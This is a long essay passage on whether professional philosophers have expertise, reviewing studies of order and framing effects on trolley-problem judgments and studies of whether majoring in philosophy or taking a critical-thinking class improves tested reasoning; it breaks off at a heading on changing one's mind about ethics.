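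Bach thinks some philosophers might reliably recognize accurate theories, even though philosophers disagree so much about which theories are accurate. The profession as a whole does not know who these philosophers are, but a group can lack an ability that some of its members have. For example, jazz musicians as a group cannot play the flute, but some of them play it very well.

He distinguishes *procedural expertise*, which is skill with tools such as logic and established distinctions, from *content expertise*, which is skill at finding accurate theories. Teachers can train procedural expertise by correcting students who misuse the tools. But good technique leads to accurate theories only if the rules it follows are good. A quack can train students to apply snake oil exactly according to the rules, and their patients will be no healthier.

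Bach proposes that the feedback for content expertise comes from a theory's simplicity, explanatory power and ability to unify different phenomena. People learn to recognize these qualities in daily life. For example, someone who wonders how mice are getting into the basement forms a theory, blocks a hole, and sees whether the mice come back. Bach suggests that after enough such experience, people acquire a sense of what good theories are like, and that some philosophers learn to apply it to philosophy.

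This is the most detailed account of how philosophers could learn without being told the answers, but each step is open to doubt. Bach assumes without argument that simplicity and explanatory power are signs of truth in philosophy, not just conveniences. The theory about mice could also be tested by observation. If a homeowner's preference for simple explanations misled her, she would find out, whereas a philosopher with the same preference might never do so.

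Bach also infers that if some philosophers are good at finding accurate theories, philosophers will be more accurate than novices on average. This follows only if training doesn't make the other philosophers less accurate. Suppose five of ten novices guess the right answer to a yes-or-no question, while one of ten philosophers knows the answer and the other nine follow a mistaken fashion. The philosophers are then less accurate on average, even though one of them is the only person who knows the answer. Bach acknowledges that there is no guarantee against this, and that most schools of thought might even have made their graduates worse at recognizing good theories.

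### The feedback on each ability

So far I have treated philosophical skill as one or two things. Jennifer Nado holds that philosophers' expertise may lie in skills other than judging cases, although she does not offer this as a rebuttal of the experimental critics. De Cruz's *Where Philosophical Intuitions Come From* describes philosophers as expert *elicitors* of intuitions. On this view, Gettier's special skill was constructing a situation that makes people see the problem, which they may need no special skill to do. The feedback available for these skills varies widely. The times in the table are rough estimates.

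| Ability | What can reveal a mistake | How soon | What can stay wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking whether a conclusion follows | The rules of logic, applied by a teacher, a reader or a computer | Minutes to days | The premises |
| Proposing a definition | A counterexample | Often within weeks of others seeing it | The verdict on the counterexample |
| Constructing a case | Readers who find a gap in the description or do not respond as expected | Minutes to weeks | Whether the response is correct |
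| Judging a case | Other people's judgments of the case | Immediately | A mistake that everyone shares |
| Choosing between whole theories | Almost nothing; colleagues' objections and preferences | Decades, if ever | How much each theory's faults should count |
| Choosing a question to work on | Whether the work leads to ideas that others use | Years to decades | What a different question would have produced |

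Checking arguments is the clearest case of a philosophical skill that people can learn through correction. The standard does not depend on whether the teacher likes the conclusion, and a student who disagrees can go through the steps again. Feedback on definitions is nearly as good. An epistemologist who presents a new definition of knowledge to a seminar may hear a counterexample within the hour, and often the only thing left to dispute is whether the case described counts as knowledge.

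Someone who judges cases receives plenty of feedback. A student who says that Smith knows will hear within seconds that most philosophers disagree. This feedback is clear and timely, so reliability is the only one of Clarke's three requirements in doubt. The teacher's role closely resembles the experimenter's in the card-sorting experiment, except that the experimenter made up the rule and so cannot be wrong about it. If a teacher is wrong about knowledge, a diligent student will learn the mistake.

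*Forming Impressions*, a 2020 book on expertise in perception and intuition, argues that philosophers can improve on their initial verdicts by drawing distinctions, clarifying meanings and comparing cases. For example, readers of Saul Kripke's *Naming and Necessity* reach its famous thought experiment about the name "Gödel" in the second lecture, after a whole lecture of preparation. They may therefore see more clearly what to say about the case than people who meet it in a survey. A commenter on a summary of the book objected that this preparation changes what people find convincing without showing that it brings them closer to the truth. The reply was that it may be enough to know in general that drawing distinctions often helps. That seems right where a distinction removes a plain misunderstanding of the story. It is less reassuring where two philosophers understand the story equally well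 and have reasoned their way to opposite verdicts.

The feedback on whole theories is poorer still. Ruth Millikan's theory of functions holds, roughly, that a thing's function is whatever earlier things of its kind did that explains why more of them came to exist. The function of a liver is to detoxify blood, and the function of a headlight is to light the road. Millikan applies the same idea to beliefs, whose function is to help people satisfy their desires. If lightning struck a swamp and happened to produce a creature that behaved like an intelligent person, the creature would have no ancestors, so on this theory it would have no beliefs. Some philosophers regard this consequence as a serious fault, while others accept that it follows but think a theory of belief does not have to cover creatures made by lightning. Unlike with a failed definition, no one can check a condition to find out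 who is right.

When someone chooses a question, nobody sees what the rejected questions would have led to, just as a hiring manager never learns how rejected applicants would have performed.

### The limits of Gettier's correction

Gettier's paper is perhaps the best example of feedback working in philosophy. But the correction depended on the verdict that Smith, the character in its examples, lacks knowledge, and nothing independent had tested that verdict. If the verdict were mistaken, the paper would have led epistemologists away from a true theory, and to them this would have looked just like progress.

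Compare the way an engineer checks a new thermometer. She puts it in melting ice, which she knows to be at zero degrees Celsius, before she trusts it anywhere else. Irikefe, in *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions*, attributes to Robert Cummins, Weinberg and Avner Baz the objection that philosophers have no such check on their intuitions, and so cannot rule out that quirks of their own minds have badly distorted their theories. (Calibrating here means checking an instrument against something known, and not matching confidence to accuracy.)

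The objection does not show that the verdict about Smith is wrong, or even doubtful. Gettier's reason for the verdict is that Smith's belief is true because of coins he knows nothing about. Anyone can examine that reason, and it explains why the case differs from one in which Smith has counted the coins in his own pocket and seen his own letter of appointment. But the reason supports the verdict only if a belief that is true by this sort of luck is not knowledge, and philosophers accept that principle largely because of their verdicts on similar cases. The verdicts and the principle do support each other to some extent, as witnesses who agree do. How much depends on whether the verdicts could all be wrong for the same reason.

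If "knowledge" means whatever competent speakers use the word for, then widespread agreement about ordinary cases is good evidence of what the word covers, and a student who learns to agree has learned something true. The same reasoning is much less plausible for moral questions, because a whole society can wrongly agree that a practice is acceptable. Ryberg's version of the challenge, which concerns moral questions, is therefore harder to answer than one about knowledge.

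### Does practice on one problem help with the next?

Even good feedback is useful only if problems resemble each other, as some philosophical problems clearly do. For example, Smith's belief about the coins in Gettier's case and James's belief about the dog in the field are both reasonable, and both seem to be true by luck. A student who remembers Gettier's case only as a story about a job application will not see the connection, but one who remembers its structure probably will.

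Research on analogy suggests that experience improves this ability. Bach imagines two mathematics students working on a conditional probability problem about sales of crude oil. One is reminded of a probability problem about soil erosion, which has the same structure, and the other of a quadratic equation about the density of crude oil. Experts tend to recall problems with the same structure, while novices tend to recall problems about the same subject. Experiments by Laura Kotovsky and Dedre Gentner suggest that people can learn to notice such structures by comparing examples, even if nobody tells them whether they are right. Philosophers compare examples all the time, so they could plausibly acquire this skill with little feedback. But Bach concedes that carrying a claim over to a new problem is no advantage if the claim is false.

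There is some evidence that the benefit for case judgments is narrow. Bartosz Maćkiewicz, Katarzyna Kuś and Witold Hensel followed undergraduate philosophy students for three and a half years. According to Daily Nous' *Does Studying Philosophy Develop Special Skills That Improve One’s Intuitions?*, they concluded that the students' verdicts differed from other people's because the students had been taught the standard interpretation of those particular cases. This is expected if students learn mainly from the teacher's reaction.

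Skill in logic should carry over between subjects, because an invalid form of argument is invalid whether the subject is knowledge or free will. But it is unclear whether correctly judging how much simplicity matters in a theory of knowledge teaches a philosopher anything about how much it matters in ethics. A philosopher may also choose between whole theories only a handful of times in a career, on subjects that have little in common, while a weather forecaster makes thousands of forecasts. Even if someone announced the correct theory at the end of each debate, the philosopher might get too few answers to learn from.

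## Do professional philosophers judge thought experiments better than others?

*An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise* reports that the vast majority of 4,087 philosophers surveyed in 96 countries believed in moral expertise and thought that philosophical training contributes to it. Researchers have tested this kind of belief by giving philosophers and other people the same cases and changing something that should not matter, such as the order of the cases. Most of these experiments concern ethics, and in most of them philosophers' verdicts shifted about as much as other people's.

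### The same cases in a different order

Many of the experiments use the trolley problem, which Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. In a version called Switch, a runaway boxcar is heading for five people. Someone can flip a switch to divert it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one person instead. In Push, the only way to save the five is to push a hiker with a heavy backpack into the boxcar's path, which will kill him. Many people accept flipping the switch, but most reject pushing the hiker.

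In *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) gave these cases to 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, 94% of whom had doctorates, and to 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). Half saw Drop instead of Push. In Drop, someone pulls a lever that opens a trapdoor, and a person falls in front of the boxcar.

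Participants who saw Switch first gave it an average rating of 3.2, which is slightly good. Those who had just rated Push or Drop gave it 4.2, which is slightly bad. The ratings of Push changed much less, from 5.5 when it came first to 5.2 when it came second. So people who started with Push tended to judge Switch harshly as well, while people who started with Switch still condemned pushing. The order therefore affected whether people treated the two actions as morally alike. These are the figures for everyone who saw Switch and Push, philosophers and other academics together, leaving out the few people who rated Switch worse:

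| Rating | Switch first | Push first |
|---|---|---|
| Both actions the same | 24% | 45% |
| Push worse | 76% | 55% |

Participants saw the cases in random order, so the two groups should have been alike in other respects, and the order is the best explanation for the gap of 21 percentage points. Reading about two actions in a different order cannot make either of them better or worse, so one group made more mistakes than the other whichever answer is right. If the two actions are morally equivalent, 76% of the people who saw Switch first were wrong, compared with 55% of those who saw Push first. If pushing is worse, 24% of the first group and 45% of the second were wrong.

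Perhaps the first case gives people a good reason to reconsider the next one. Reading Push may remind someone that flipping the switch also kills a person. But then the people who read Switch first judged it without considering something they should have, and a philosopher's opinion of Switch still depends on which case came first.

Philosophers' judgments also shifted with the order of the cases. Their shift was slightly smaller than that of the other academics, but the difference was not statistically significant. Among professors who specialize in ethics, 26% rated the two actions the same when Switch came first and 56% when it came second. For the remaining philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%. The larger shift among specialists may be due to chance, but there is no sign that specializing in ethics made philosophers less susceptible to the order of the cases.

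This experiment repeated an earlier one, but the researchers recruited from departments they had not contacted before. The earlier experiment, reported in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012), compared philosophers with other academics and with people who had no advanced degree. It also used cases that contrast doing harm with failing to help, such as snatching a life preserver from a drowning person and not offering one's own. Other cases concerned *moral luck*, where two people behave identically, for example by driving drunk, but only one of them kills somebody. All three groups showed order effects of similar size. *Are Intuitions About Moral Relevance Susceptible to Framing Effects* lists several other studies in which people judged Switch more harshly after a case like Push, so the basic effect is well established.

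### From verdicts to principles

In 2012 the order also seemed to affect which general principles philosophers accepted. The *doctrine of double effect* holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than to cause the same harm as a foreseen side effect. It would explain why pushing the hiker is worse than flipping the switch, because pushing uses the hiker's body to stop the boxcar. At the end of the survey, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked participants whether they agreed with the doctrine.

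Schwitzgebel (2012) found in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement of the Famous "Doctrine of the Double Effect"* that 62% of philosophers who saw Switch before Push endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who saw Push first. When the order of the moral luck cases favoured the same answer as the order of Switch and Push, the figures were 70% and 28%. Everyone had read all the cases before they were asked about the doctrine, so a difference in information can't explain the gap. Schwitzgebel concluded that some philosophers had let the order decide their verdicts and then chosen a principle to justify them.

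If he is right, this is worse than an unsteady verdict, because philosophers often use principles to check their verdicts. But the effect did not appear again in 2015, when 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine if Switch came first and 62% if it came second. The later survey had no moral luck cases, and a third of the philosophers had heard of research on how philosophers respond to trolley problems. Only 66 of those who had not heard of it took the version closest to the original, too few for a useful comparison. There is therefore much stronger evidence that order affects philosophers' verdicts than that it affects their principles.

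### The same facts in different words

The 2015 participants also answered a version of a problem that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981, in which a disease will kill 800 people if nobody acts. Some participants read that Program A will save 200 people, while Program B has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and a three-in-four chance of saving no one. Others read about the same programs in terms of deaths, with 600 people dying under Program A. People usually prefer the certain result when they read about lives saved, and the gamble when they read about deaths.

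Philosophers also chose the gamble more often when the problem mentioned deaths than when it mentioned lives saved. On the first such problem they saw, 79% chose it with the deaths wording and 32% with the lives-saved wording, compared with 83% and 43% of the other academics. Sixty-two percent of the philosophers said they were already familiar with such effects, but familiarity did not make the effect smaller.

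David Mandel has suggested that the different answers might be rational. People could take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "600 people will die" to mean at least 600. On those readings, the certain result is more attractive in the "saved" version than in the "die" version. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have influenced answers to the second problem each person read as much as answers to the first, but the second answers moved toward what people had chosen in the first. They also expected philosophers familiar with the problem to know that the numbers were exact. They leave open that another interpretation could make the answers rational.

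In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann tested moral philosophers and laypeople for five such effects in a large online experiment. In one case, a shark is swimming toward five people. Carl, standing on a pier, can divert it by making loud noises, but the shark will then kill a fisherman. Some participants rated whether Carl should make the noises, "which will result in the five swimmers being saved". For others, the sentence mentioned the fisherman's death instead. The difference in wording significantly influenced laypeople but not moral philosophers.

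With all five cases combined, the changes influenced both groups. The influence on laypeople was somewhat larger, but not significantly so, and the disease problem had the largest effect. Horvath and Wiegmann think that the philosophers had a real advantage in the shark case. They may be right, but a result can be significant in one group and not in another even if the groups hardly differ. One of the researchers also acknowledged that the shark result would not be significant after correcting for testing several effects at once. Horvath and Wiegmann add that nobody can tell by reflection alone which irrelevant changes philosophers will resist, so even a real advantage on some cases would give philosophers little reason to trust their verdicts on untested ones.

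### Stories about oneself or someone else

*Moral intuitions* (Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich, 2013) used a case devised by Bernard Williams, in which a visitor to a South American town finds soldiers about to execute twenty people. The captain offers to free the rest if the visitor shoots one of them. Participants judged whether the visitor was morally obligated to do so. Some read that the visitor was "you", and others that it was someone called Jim.

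Among 40 undergraduates, 19% said that they themselves would be obligated to shoot, while 53% said that Jim would be. Among 62 philosophers with doctorates surveyed at a conference, the difference went the other way. Of those who read about themselves, 36% said they would be obligated to shoot, while 9% of those who read about Jim said he would be. In a version of Switch, 89% of philosophers thought it permissible to flip the switch themselves, and 64% thought it permissible for a man called John. An earlier study of undergraduates had found 65% for themselves and 90% for someone else.

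If these results were reliable, they would show that philosophers can judge differently from students without judging better. It seems no more reasonable to excuse Jim from a duty that one would have oneself than to excuse oneself from a duty that Jim would have. Tobia and his co-authors consider the reply that the change of person could matter because philosophers might believe they have better motives than Jim. They answer that anyone defending philosophers in this way would have to show both that philosophers believe this and that the belief is true.

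But the samples were small. If half of the 62 philosophers read each version, the gap between 36% and 9% is about eight people. Tobia, Chapman and Stich later found the effect again, but Horvath and Wiegmann did not find it in either group and mention another failed replication. They conclude that the effect probably doesn't exist, so the case against philosophers' expertise should not rest on it.

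### Personality and free will

Schulz, Cokely and Feltz (2011), in *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility*, tested whether personality, an influence from outside the experiment, predicts expert judgments. They developed a test of knowledge about the free will debate and used it, rather than a philosophy degree, to identify experts. Even among the experts, more extraverted people were more inclined to judge that someone can be free and responsible when earlier causes determine their actions.

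The link between extraversion and experts' views on free will is weaker evidence of error than an order effect. The researchers could not make anyone more extraverted and see whether the verdict changed, so something else that goes with extraversion may explain the difference. Extraversion might also improve people's judgment, perhaps because outgoing people have more experience of blaming and forgiving others and so understand responsibility better. But if extraversion is unrelated to the truth about free will, some experts hold their views partly because of a trait that gives them no reason to hold them.

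### Steadiness and accuracy

Experimenters can measure how steady people's verdicts are without knowing the right answer. If someone's verdict on Switch changes with the order of the cases, and there is a right answer, at least one of the two verdicts is mistaken. But steady verdicts can also be mistaken. Someone might always say that Gettier's character Smith knows his conclusion about the ten coins, however the cases are worded or ordered. If Gettier was right, that person is wrong every time. So philosophers could pass all of these tests and still be poor judges.

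People can also be more accurate than others without being steadier. Suppose that pushing is worse than flipping the switch, and that 90% of philosophers say so when the cases come in one order and 70% when they come in the other, compared with 60% and 40% of students. The order shifts both groups by 20 points, but the philosophers are right far more often. Williamson and Devitt raised this possibility.

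Moral philosophers are unlikely to be much more accurate than laypeople on the moral cases tested so far. Horvath and Wiegmann found that the two groups gave fairly similar answers, with nothing like the gap between experts and beginners in chess or mathematics. If two groups answer yes to a question equally often, they are right equally often, whatever the correct answer is. Philosophers might still do much better on cases that experimenters haven't used.

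When philosophers' answers do differ from other people's, someone has to show that the philosophers' answers are better. Tobia and colleagues point out that this is hard in ethics, because most of philosophers' preferred methods for checking a moral claim themselves rely on moral intuitions.

### What would a successful defense require?

Horvath and Wiegmann (2016) set out what direct evidence for the expertise defense would have to show:

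1. Experts' intuitions differ significantly from laypeople's.
2. Experts' intuitions are better.
3. Experts' intuitions agree with the philosophical consensus about the cases.

The third requirement matters because philosophers base arguments on verdicts they assume other philosophers share. If trained philosophers do not find those verdicts intuitive, their expertise cannot support the arguments.

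Horvath and Wiegmann ran two experiments comparing epistemology experts' intuitions about knowledge with those of laypeople. They concluded that the experts' intuitions were superior in some respects, so the first two requirements have some support in this field. But the experts tended to say that people know in cases like that of Henry and the fake barns. The standard verdict is that Henry does not know, and philosophers have used it for decades to reject theories of knowledge. Either that verdict or many experts' intuitions about the case are wrong, so the third requirement is not met for one of the most famous cases in epistemology.

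The evidence of expertise is weaker for moral philosophers. Their answers mostly resemble other people's, and the only evidence that their answers are steadier is the doubtful result about the shark. The third requirement is hard to apply because moral philosophers often have no consensus to agree with. For example, in 2015 only about 60% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect.

Meeting the third requirement would also be weaker evidence of good judgment than it seems. The study of undergraduates by Maćkiewicz and his colleagues suggests that people can agree with the consensus because they remember it. A test of judgment therefore needs cases that the experts have not studied.

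### Do surveys test the right skill?

That is hard to arrange, and the use of famous cases makes the results puzzling. Rini, in *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, points out that most moral philosophers have taught the trolley problem, and some have published on it. One would expect them simply to report the view they already held, even if philosophers have no special expertise. In that case, the order of the cases should have made no difference in the 2012 study, and neither should the change from "you" to Jim or John in the 2013 study. She asks why these changes did seem to make a difference, and considers four explanations:

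- Some participants may not have known the cases, and so were not experts in the relevant sense.
- Some may have answered too quickly to recognize them.
- Some may never have formed an opinion, and gave one only because the survey offered no way to decline.
- Some may have opinions that change from one occasion to another.

Rini thinks the first three explanations do not threaten the expertise defense. Its supporters do not claim that philosophers judge well when they are distracted or have no settled view. In an earlier survey by Bourget and Chalmers, only 47.9% of philosophers gave a simple answer to the trolley problem, while the rest leaned one way or chose some other response. Philosophers are supposed to use *considered judgments* in their theories, a term Rini takes from John Rawls. These are verdicts a person reaches attentively, feels confident about and holds over time.

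Changing opinions would be a problem only if philosophers don't know that theirs change. Someone who feels torn about the doctrine of double effect can avoid resting an argument on it. Rini cites an experiment by Jennifer Cole Wright in which the order of cases had less influence on verdicts that people held confidently. The participants were not philosophers, but the result suggests that people can sometimes tell which of their verdicts are unsteady. Rini adds that the order swayed only a minority of philosophers, 42% by her estimate for the doctrine of double effect (the difference between 70% and 28%). The true share could be higher, because people who shift in opposite directions cancel each other out.

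Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested part of this explanation in 2015. Of the philosophers they surveyed, 40% said they had already had a stable opinion about the trolley problem and the doctrine, and 20% considered themselves experts on these issues. Neither group's judgments were steadier than those of other philosophers. The groups were fairly small, so the researchers could have missed a modest benefit, but some philosophers who thought their minds were made up seem to have been mistaken. Rini also recommends asking the same philosophers about the same cases twice, at different times, recording how confident they are and letting them answer "not sure". This would be a better test because it would show directly whether individuals change their minds without realizing it.

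Rini also distinguishes having better intuitions from making better use of them. Philosophers could have the same quick reactions as everyone else but be better at noticing which ones to discard. Most of the experiments do not test this skill. The best evidence that philosophers lack it was the 2012 finding about principles, where they seemed to build on distorted verdicts instead of discarding them. However, that finding did not appear again.

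### Asking people to reflect first

Perhaps the participants just needed to slow down. In 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked half of them to think about arguments for and against each action, and about how they might respond to other versions or descriptions of the case. They also made these participants wait at least fifteen seconds before answering. The instruction to think about other versions was close to a hint, since anyone who did so for Switch might well think of Push.

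The instructions had some effect. The median time for the first trolley case rose from 49 seconds to 98, and people who reflected were less likely to rate the two actions the same (39% did, compared with 54% of the others). But the order and wording influenced them just as much as the others, whether or not they were philosophers. This surprised Schwitzgebel and Cushman. They are still inclined to think that people with enough expertise would not be much swayed by such things, but they have found no evidence of it. They suggest that training with feedback might reduce bias more effectively than reflection, though philosophers may lack such feedback.

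Answering a survey alone in a minute and a half is still very different from how philosophers usually work. Someone who writes a paper on the trolley problem may spend months on it, and will discuss it with people who disagree. If one of them read Push first and the other read Switch first, their disagreement could lead them to notice that the order had influenced them. Such correction is less likely if everyone met the cases in the same order. In 2008 the philosopher Michael Otsuka raised this worry about the Loop case, in which the sidetrack leads back toward the five and only the body of the one person stops the trolley. Moral philosophers widely think it permissible to divert the trolley in Loop, but they first met it alongside the ordinary Switch case. When Otsuka showed students a case like Push and then a new version of Loop, most of those who gave an opinion said diverting the trolley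 was wrong.

There is little evidence about whether months of work remove these influences. In the comments on his 2012 post, Schwitzgebel said that he and Cushman had taken a preliminary look at whether the order of cases in published papers on the trolley problem was related to the view the author defended. They saw no strong relationship. This is mildly encouraging, but authors may not present the cases in the order they first encountered them, and may choose an order that suits their conclusion.

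## Does studying philosophy improve reasoning that can be tested?

Professional philosophers' verdicts on moral cases shift with the order of the cases, but philosophers also reason, and some reasoning is easy to test. A logic puzzle, unlike the trolley problem, has an answer that can be checked. If studying philosophy improves reasoning, philosophy students should improve at such puzzles more than students of other subjects do.

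Philosophers have pointed out since the 1980s that philosophy majors do remarkably well on the GRE and the LSAT, the American admission tests for graduate school and law school. Many departments advertise the scores. But high scores do not show that philosophy courses helped, because people who already reason well may be more likely to choose philosophy (a *selection effect*).

### Who chooses philosophy?

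The bat-and-ball puzzle comes from the *Cognitive Reflection Test*, which Shane Frederick published in 2005. Another of its three questions is how long 100 machines would take to make 100 widgets if 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5 widgets. The answer is 5 minutes, because each machine makes one widget in that time, but many people think of 100 minutes. The test measures whether people check the first answer that comes to mind, and people who have studied philosophy do unusually well on it.

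Prinzing and Vazquez (2024), in *Does Studying Philosophy Make People Better Thinkers?*, looked for selection by testing 157 students in the first week of an introductory philosophy course at the University of North Carolina. They used a later version of the test, with four questions that need less arithmetic. One asks which position a runner holds after overtaking the person in second place, and the answer is second, not first. The students gave more correct answers than American adults at every level of education, including people with graduate degrees. The course had hardly begun, so it cannot have made them so reflective.

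Prinzing and Vazquez compared the students with adults in general, not with other students at the same university, so part of the gap may reflect who gets into the university rather than who chooses philosophy. Either way, the students already had the skill when they began studying philosophy. But they resembled other adults on general questionnaires about open-mindedness and intellectual humility, traits that people associate with philosophers.

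Prinzing and Vazquez also reanalysed another researcher's data on 678 adults. Among people without doctorates, those who had studied philosophy did much better than others on logic problems and on a longer reflection test. Philosophers with doctorates did no better than physicians, lawyers and other people with advanced degrees. Both groups scored close to the maximum, so harder questions might have separated them.

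In 2024, the two researchers concluded that there was no strong evidence either way about whether studying philosophy makes people better thinkers. They revised that conclusion a year later, when they had much better data.

### Comparing students who started level

Prinzing and Vazquez (2025), in *Studying Philosophy Does Make People Better Thinkers*, used surveys of 649,511 students, including 4,843 philosophy majors, at 804 American colleges and universities. A research institute at the University of California, Los Angeles, collected the surveys between 1990 and 2019. Students filled in one survey at the start of their first year and another at the end of their last, so Prinzing and Vazquez could compare students who were similar when they arrived.

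Suppose two students enter college with the same scores on the SAT, an admissions test with a verbal and a mathematical section. One majors in philosophy and the other in history, and four years later the philosophy student does better on the GRE. Family income, good schools and natural talent all affect test results, but their effects were mostly already present when the two students got the same SAT scores. So the later difference is more likely to come from something that happened in college. To make this comparison across all students, researchers use a statistical model to predict each student's GRE score from their SAT scores, then check whether philosophy majors score higher than predicted.

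The researchers compared scores on the LSAT, the verbal and quantitative sections of the GRE, and two self-rating scales. On the Habits of Mind scale, students reported how often in the past year they had, for example, supported their opinions with a logical argument. The Pluralistic Orientation scale mainly measured open-mindedness. For these two scales, the researchers adjusted for students' first-year ratings instead of their SAT scores.

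| Outcome | Philosophy majors compared with other students, after adjustment | Rank among majors |
|---|---|---|
| GRE Verbal (maximum 800) | 573 against 540, a difference of 0.48 standard deviations | 1st of 57 |
| LSAT (maximum 180) | 157 against 155, a difference of 0.35 standard deviations | 1st of 57 |
| GRE Quantitative | No significant difference | 30th of 57 |
| Habits of Mind | 0.24 standard deviations higher | 1st of 62 |
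| Pluralistic Orientation | 0.21 standard deviations higher | 6th of 62 |

Selection was also substantial. A student whose SAT verbal score was one standard deviation higher had 57% greater odds of majoring in philosophy. After the adjustment, philosophy majors still did better on everything except mathematics. That exception makes it less likely that they did well only because they were more ambitious or prepared harder for tests, since either should have improved their mathematics as well.

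In an appendix, Prinzing and Vazquez checked the results with a different method. They estimated how likely each student was to major in philosophy, given SAT scores, sex, race, religion, family income, politics, parents' education, academic self-confidence and college. They then gave more weight to philosophy majors with a low estimated likelihood and to other students with a high one. The results hardly changed. Majoring in philosophy was associated with about 30 more points on the GRE Verbal, 2 more on the LSAT and 0.3 standard deviations more on each self-rating.

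Neither method can adjust for things that nobody measured. The SAT has no section on logical reasoning, as Prinzing and Vazquez acknowledge, so philosophy majors may already have been better at logic than their SAT scores suggested. SAT scores are also imperfect measures of what the SAT does test. If two students both score 650, but one comes from a group that averages 700 and the other from a group that averages 550, the first probably scored below their ability and the second above it. The first is therefore likely to do better on the next test, even if both learn the same amount in college. Philosophy majors start with higher verbal scores, so some of their apparent gain could come from this effect. The students also reported their own test scores, and may have misremembered or exaggerated them.

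Another difficulty is that only some students take the GRE or LSAT. If only the best philosophy majors took them, while average students from other subjects did too, philosophy would seem to improve reasoning more than it does. The researchers found that students with high SAT scores were more likely to take the later tests, but that this tendency was no stronger among philosophy majors than among others. This check would miss selection on anything the SAT does not measure. Philosophy majors were about three and a half times as likely as others to take the LSAT, and those who discovered in college that they were good at logic may have been especially keen to take it.

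The self-ratings are weaker evidence than the test scores because high ratings may partly reflect coursework. Prinzing and Vazquez asked students how often they did things such as supporting their opinions with logical arguments. A philosophy major can truthfully answer "often" because she writes argumentative essays for a grade. In *Studying philosophy does make people better thinkers* (2025), a summary for general readers, Vazquez and Prinzing disclose a grant for the research from the American Philosophical Association, which promotes philosophy.

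Despite these problems, this is the best evidence so far that philosophy majors learn something a test can measure. The survey data do not show how teachers brought this about.

### A class with constant correction

Bishop, Feltz and Conway, in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, studied a class whose methods they describe in detail. A philosophy department at a large American state university taught it as a course in critical thinking. Among other things, students learned five rules, each of which corrects a common mistake:

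- Do not infer that one thing caused another merely because they occurred together.
- Remember *regression to the mean*, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones.
- Ignore *sunk costs*, meaning money, time or effort that you cannot get back.
- Consider *opportunity costs*, or what you give up by not choosing the best alternative.
- Do not commit the *gambler's fallacy* of expecting a run of heads to make tails more likely.

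Most people already follow these rules some of the time. The training tried to get students to follow them every time, and worked as follows:

1. The teacher presents an easy case. For opportunity costs, someone may choose one of three envelopes, opens the first, finds $5 and takes it without looking in the others.
2. The students explain what is wrong with this, usually formulate the rule themselves, and commit to it in front of the class. The teacher gives them a rhyme to remember it by, such as "Causal arguments have holes if they don't have controls."
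3. For the rest of the semester, the teacher mixes in harder cases in which the rule is less obvious. Students who can see that one chocolate bar does not explain one pimple may still rely on a similar inference about capital punishment if it favours their side.
4. When students get a hard case wrong, the teacher reminds them of the easy one. They notice that they have broken a rule they publicly accepted, and correct themselves.

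Bishop and colleagues tested 397 students at the beginning and end of a semester. Of these, 113 took the critical thinking class and 284 took other introductory philosophy courses, which did not explicitly teach the rules. One question described a law in Moldova that aimed to reduce crime, and said that crime fell by 3% in the two years after the law took effect. Students rated how much reason this gave them to conclude that the law reduced crime, from 1 (no reason) to 7 (very strong reason). The right answer is a low number, since crime might have fallen anyway. The other questions about the rules worked the same way, so lower averages are better in this table.

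| Mistake | Critical thinking class, start → end | Other philosophy classes, start → end | Effect of training, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring causes from correlations | 4.34 → 2.73 | 4.54 → 4.65 | 0.91 |
| Ignoring regression to the mean | 4.52 → 2.04 | 4.74 → 4.96 | 1.42 |
| Counting sunk costs | 5.37 → 1.41 | 5.53 → 5.55 | 2.01 |
| Overlooking opportunity costs | 5.38 → 2.24 | 5.38 → 5.65 | 1.35 |
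| Gambler's fallacy | 2.19 → 2.15 | 2.30 → 2.66 | 0.18 (not significant) |

These are very large effects. Successful attempts to reduce such biases usually do so by about 0.5 standard deviations, and researchers seldom check whether the improvement lasts more than a few weeks. Both groups already answered the gambler's fallacy question well at the start, which is probably why it was an exception.

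A student could get all these questions right by distrusting every argument. To rule this out, the researchers included two good arguments. One again described the Moldovan law, but added that crime fell by only 1% in similar countries without it. At the end of the semester, students in the critical thinking class rated this argument 3.97 and the version without the comparison 2.73. Students in the other classes rated the better argument 4.24 and the worse one 4.65, so they did not treat the comparison as a reason for more confidence. The critical thinking class had taught its students to tell the two arguments apart, but they were still slightly harder on the good arguments than other students were. It is unclear whether this was healthy caution or excessive doubt.

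Sixteen months later, the researchers invited everyone to answer new questions about the same five rules. One question was whether the lives and money a country has already lost in a war are a reason to continue fighting. The students from the critical thinking class still did better on the same four rules. Across all three rounds of testing combined, the effects were between 0.83 and 1.06 standard deviations. On the last test alone, the smallest gap was about 0.64 standard deviations, for regression to the mean (averages of 3.18 and 4.25). Only 28 students from the critical thinking class took part in this follow-up, so the exact sizes are uncertain. An earlier study of 395 students by the same researchers found similar results up to 19 weeks after the class ended.

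The students chose their own courses, but this probably doesn't explain the results, since the two groups began with similar scores and only one improved. A more serious limitation is that each test had only one question per rule, always in the same format, and the researchers who gave the tests included the students' teacher. The students may have recognized what kind of answer he was looking for. The tests also don't show whether students ignore sunk costs in real decisions, such as whether to leave a bad job.

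The students in the comparison group were also studying philosophy, but after a semester they were as likely as before to count sunk costs and to mistake correlations for causes. General exposure to philosophical argument did not correct these errors, but practice with correction did. Each rule Bishop and colleagues chose forbids a particular kind of inference, so a teacher can tell at once whether a student has broken it. Kahneman and Klein would expect people to learn in this sort of environment.

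### Changing one's mind about ethics

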